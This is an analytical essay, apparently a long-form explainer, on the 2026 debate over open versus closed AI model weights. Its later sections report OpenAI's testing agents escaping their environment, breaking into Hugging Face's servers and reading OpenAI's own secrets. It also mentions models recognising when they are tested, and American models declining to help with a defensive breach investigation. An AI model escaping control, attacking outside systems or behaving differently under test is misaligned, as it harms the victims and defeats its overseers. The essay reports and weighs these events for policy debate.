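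Neither the letter's supporters nor Anthropic wanted a ban, so they disagreed less than the headlines implied. They disagreed about whether a government should be able to stop a particular release if the model failed a test. Both also had money at stake.

| Party | What it wanted in 2026 | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Support for open weights | More companies running their own models, and buying its chips to do it |
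| Replit, which sells coding tools | Continued access to Chinese models | Lower prices for the AI it builds on |
| Anthropic | Tests for all capable models, and limits on chips and copying | Weaker Chinese competition for Claude |
| Z.ai and Moonshot | Freedom to release weights | Users and influence abroad, and customers for their paid services |

Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Fortune that a ban would set "an awful precedent" and that Chinese models could apply some welcome price pressure, given how much every company was spending on AI. Lower prices are a good reason for Replit to want these models, but have no bearing on the models' safety.

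OpenAI's interest is less clear. Before it signed, the newsletter The State of AI pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all benefit if Washington restricted foreign open-weight rivals. Signing went against that interest, which makes OpenAI's support a little more credible. But signing didn't oblige it to release anything, and a company with "open" in its name would have looked bad if it hadn't signed. On 17 August Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, warned that open models with hacking skills near the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch of GLM-5.3. He could oppose a ban and still worry about one model, but OpenAI had gone from defending open weights to warning about them in about three weeks.

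American politicians worried more about where the models came from. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the use of Chinese open-weight models by US companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, according to The Record. The chairs called the trend a security risk that would take years to reverse. They wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they wanted the United States to build up its own open models. Their proposals would protect American companies from depending on Chinese software, but they wouldn't stop criminals, who can download American models as easily as Chinese ones and wouldn't follow rules for federal contractors.

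The main practical limit on the case for closed weights is that a single lab can decide only about its own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all kept the weights of their best models secret, but GLM-5.3 still appeared within the four to seven months by which open models usually trail closed ones at hacking. Closing gave defenders a head start, which they used to find flaws through Project Glasswing. Stopping such a model from coming out at all would have taken an agreement that included China.

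### Defenders who need open models

People who defend computers need to know what attackers can do, and a closed model may refuse to help them. In July 2026, Hugging Face had to investigate a break-in to its own systems, and Axios reported that it used the open model GLM-5.2 after American models declined to help. A request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out, and the American models' safeguards evidently failed to distinguish the two.

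Programmes like Glasswing are meant to solve this by giving trusted defenders a model with fewer restrictions. They work well for large companies that maintain important software. But nobody can list in advance everyone who will be attacked, and a small hospital is unlikely to have applied. The hospital could use an open model without having to persuade anyone that it is honest.

How much this helps depends on whether a defence exists. Shevlane and Dafoe had argued that publishing software flaws tends to favour defenders. A model that finds flaws should also favour defenders if they use it first. But defenders may not act first, because an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while a hospital has to install every update on equipment it can't easily switch off.

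Biology looks much worse for defenders, because people can't be patched like software. Amodei worried in his July statement that a capable model might let people quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials. A defence would take several years even if all went as well as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. He added that rigorous tests before release, rather than assumptions, should decide the question.

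If he is right about biology, a model's knowledge of viruses could make it reckless to release, even if releasing it would be reasonable based on its hacking skills alone. A developer can't release the weights for some abilities and withhold the rest, so the decision has to depend on the most dangerous ability, unless the developer can leave that ability out of the training.

### Outside study

Supporters of open weights also argue that a model becomes safer when more people study it. The tests of GLM-5.3 partly support this argument. Irregular, CAISI and Anthropic all examined the model, and Anthropic published an unflattering report on it despite being a direct competitor. Z.ai could not have demanded Claude's weights to run similar tests. Government testers have examined closed models with the safeguards off, but only because the companies let them.

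Having the weights will matter more as models get better at recognising tests. If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, researchers need to examine its internal workings, which they can do properly only with the weights.

But when someone finds a fault in an open model, the developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. After Anthropic's report, Z.ai could improve the next version of GLM, but everyone who had downloaded GLM-5.3 still had the old one. Attackers can also study an open model's weaknesses, and they don't publish what they find. The value of outside study is therefore a good reason to give researchers access to weights, but a weaker reason to release them to everybody. Supporters of openness could fairly reply that companies would then choose which researchers get access.

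### Harm from closed models

A closed model carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its agents, AI systems that act on their own, in an environment for measuring hacking skills. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. On 21 July OpenAI said that one of its models was responsible.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that run Hugging Face's site and took complete control of at least one machine. They obtained passwords or keys, looked at some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the software OpenAI uses to detect intruders. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during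 testing.

After the attack on Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI for helping with the investigation and said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He wanted every defender to have broad access to AI. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so he would probably have said something similar in any case, but he was speaking just after a closed model had attacked his company.

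The incident shows that keeping weights closed doesn't make a model safe. None of the usual advantages of an API helped, because the requests came from tests by OpenAI's own staff and there was no customer account to ban. The incident also weakens the assumption that closed weights will stay closed. If OpenAI's agents could accidentally read hundreds of the company's secrets, a government's hackers might be able to steal its weights.

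The Hugging Face incident doesn't show that releasing the same model would have been safer. OpenAI could stop its agents, find out what they had done and help repair the damage. If the weights had been public, anyone could have deliberately run the same agents against Hugging Face, and OpenAI could not have stopped them. Closed weights protect against misuse by outsiders, but these agents got out because OpenAI lost control of them, which was Alexander's original worry about AI.

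Anthropic's proposal for tests before release would catch some dangerous models, both open and closed, but it wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so during testing.
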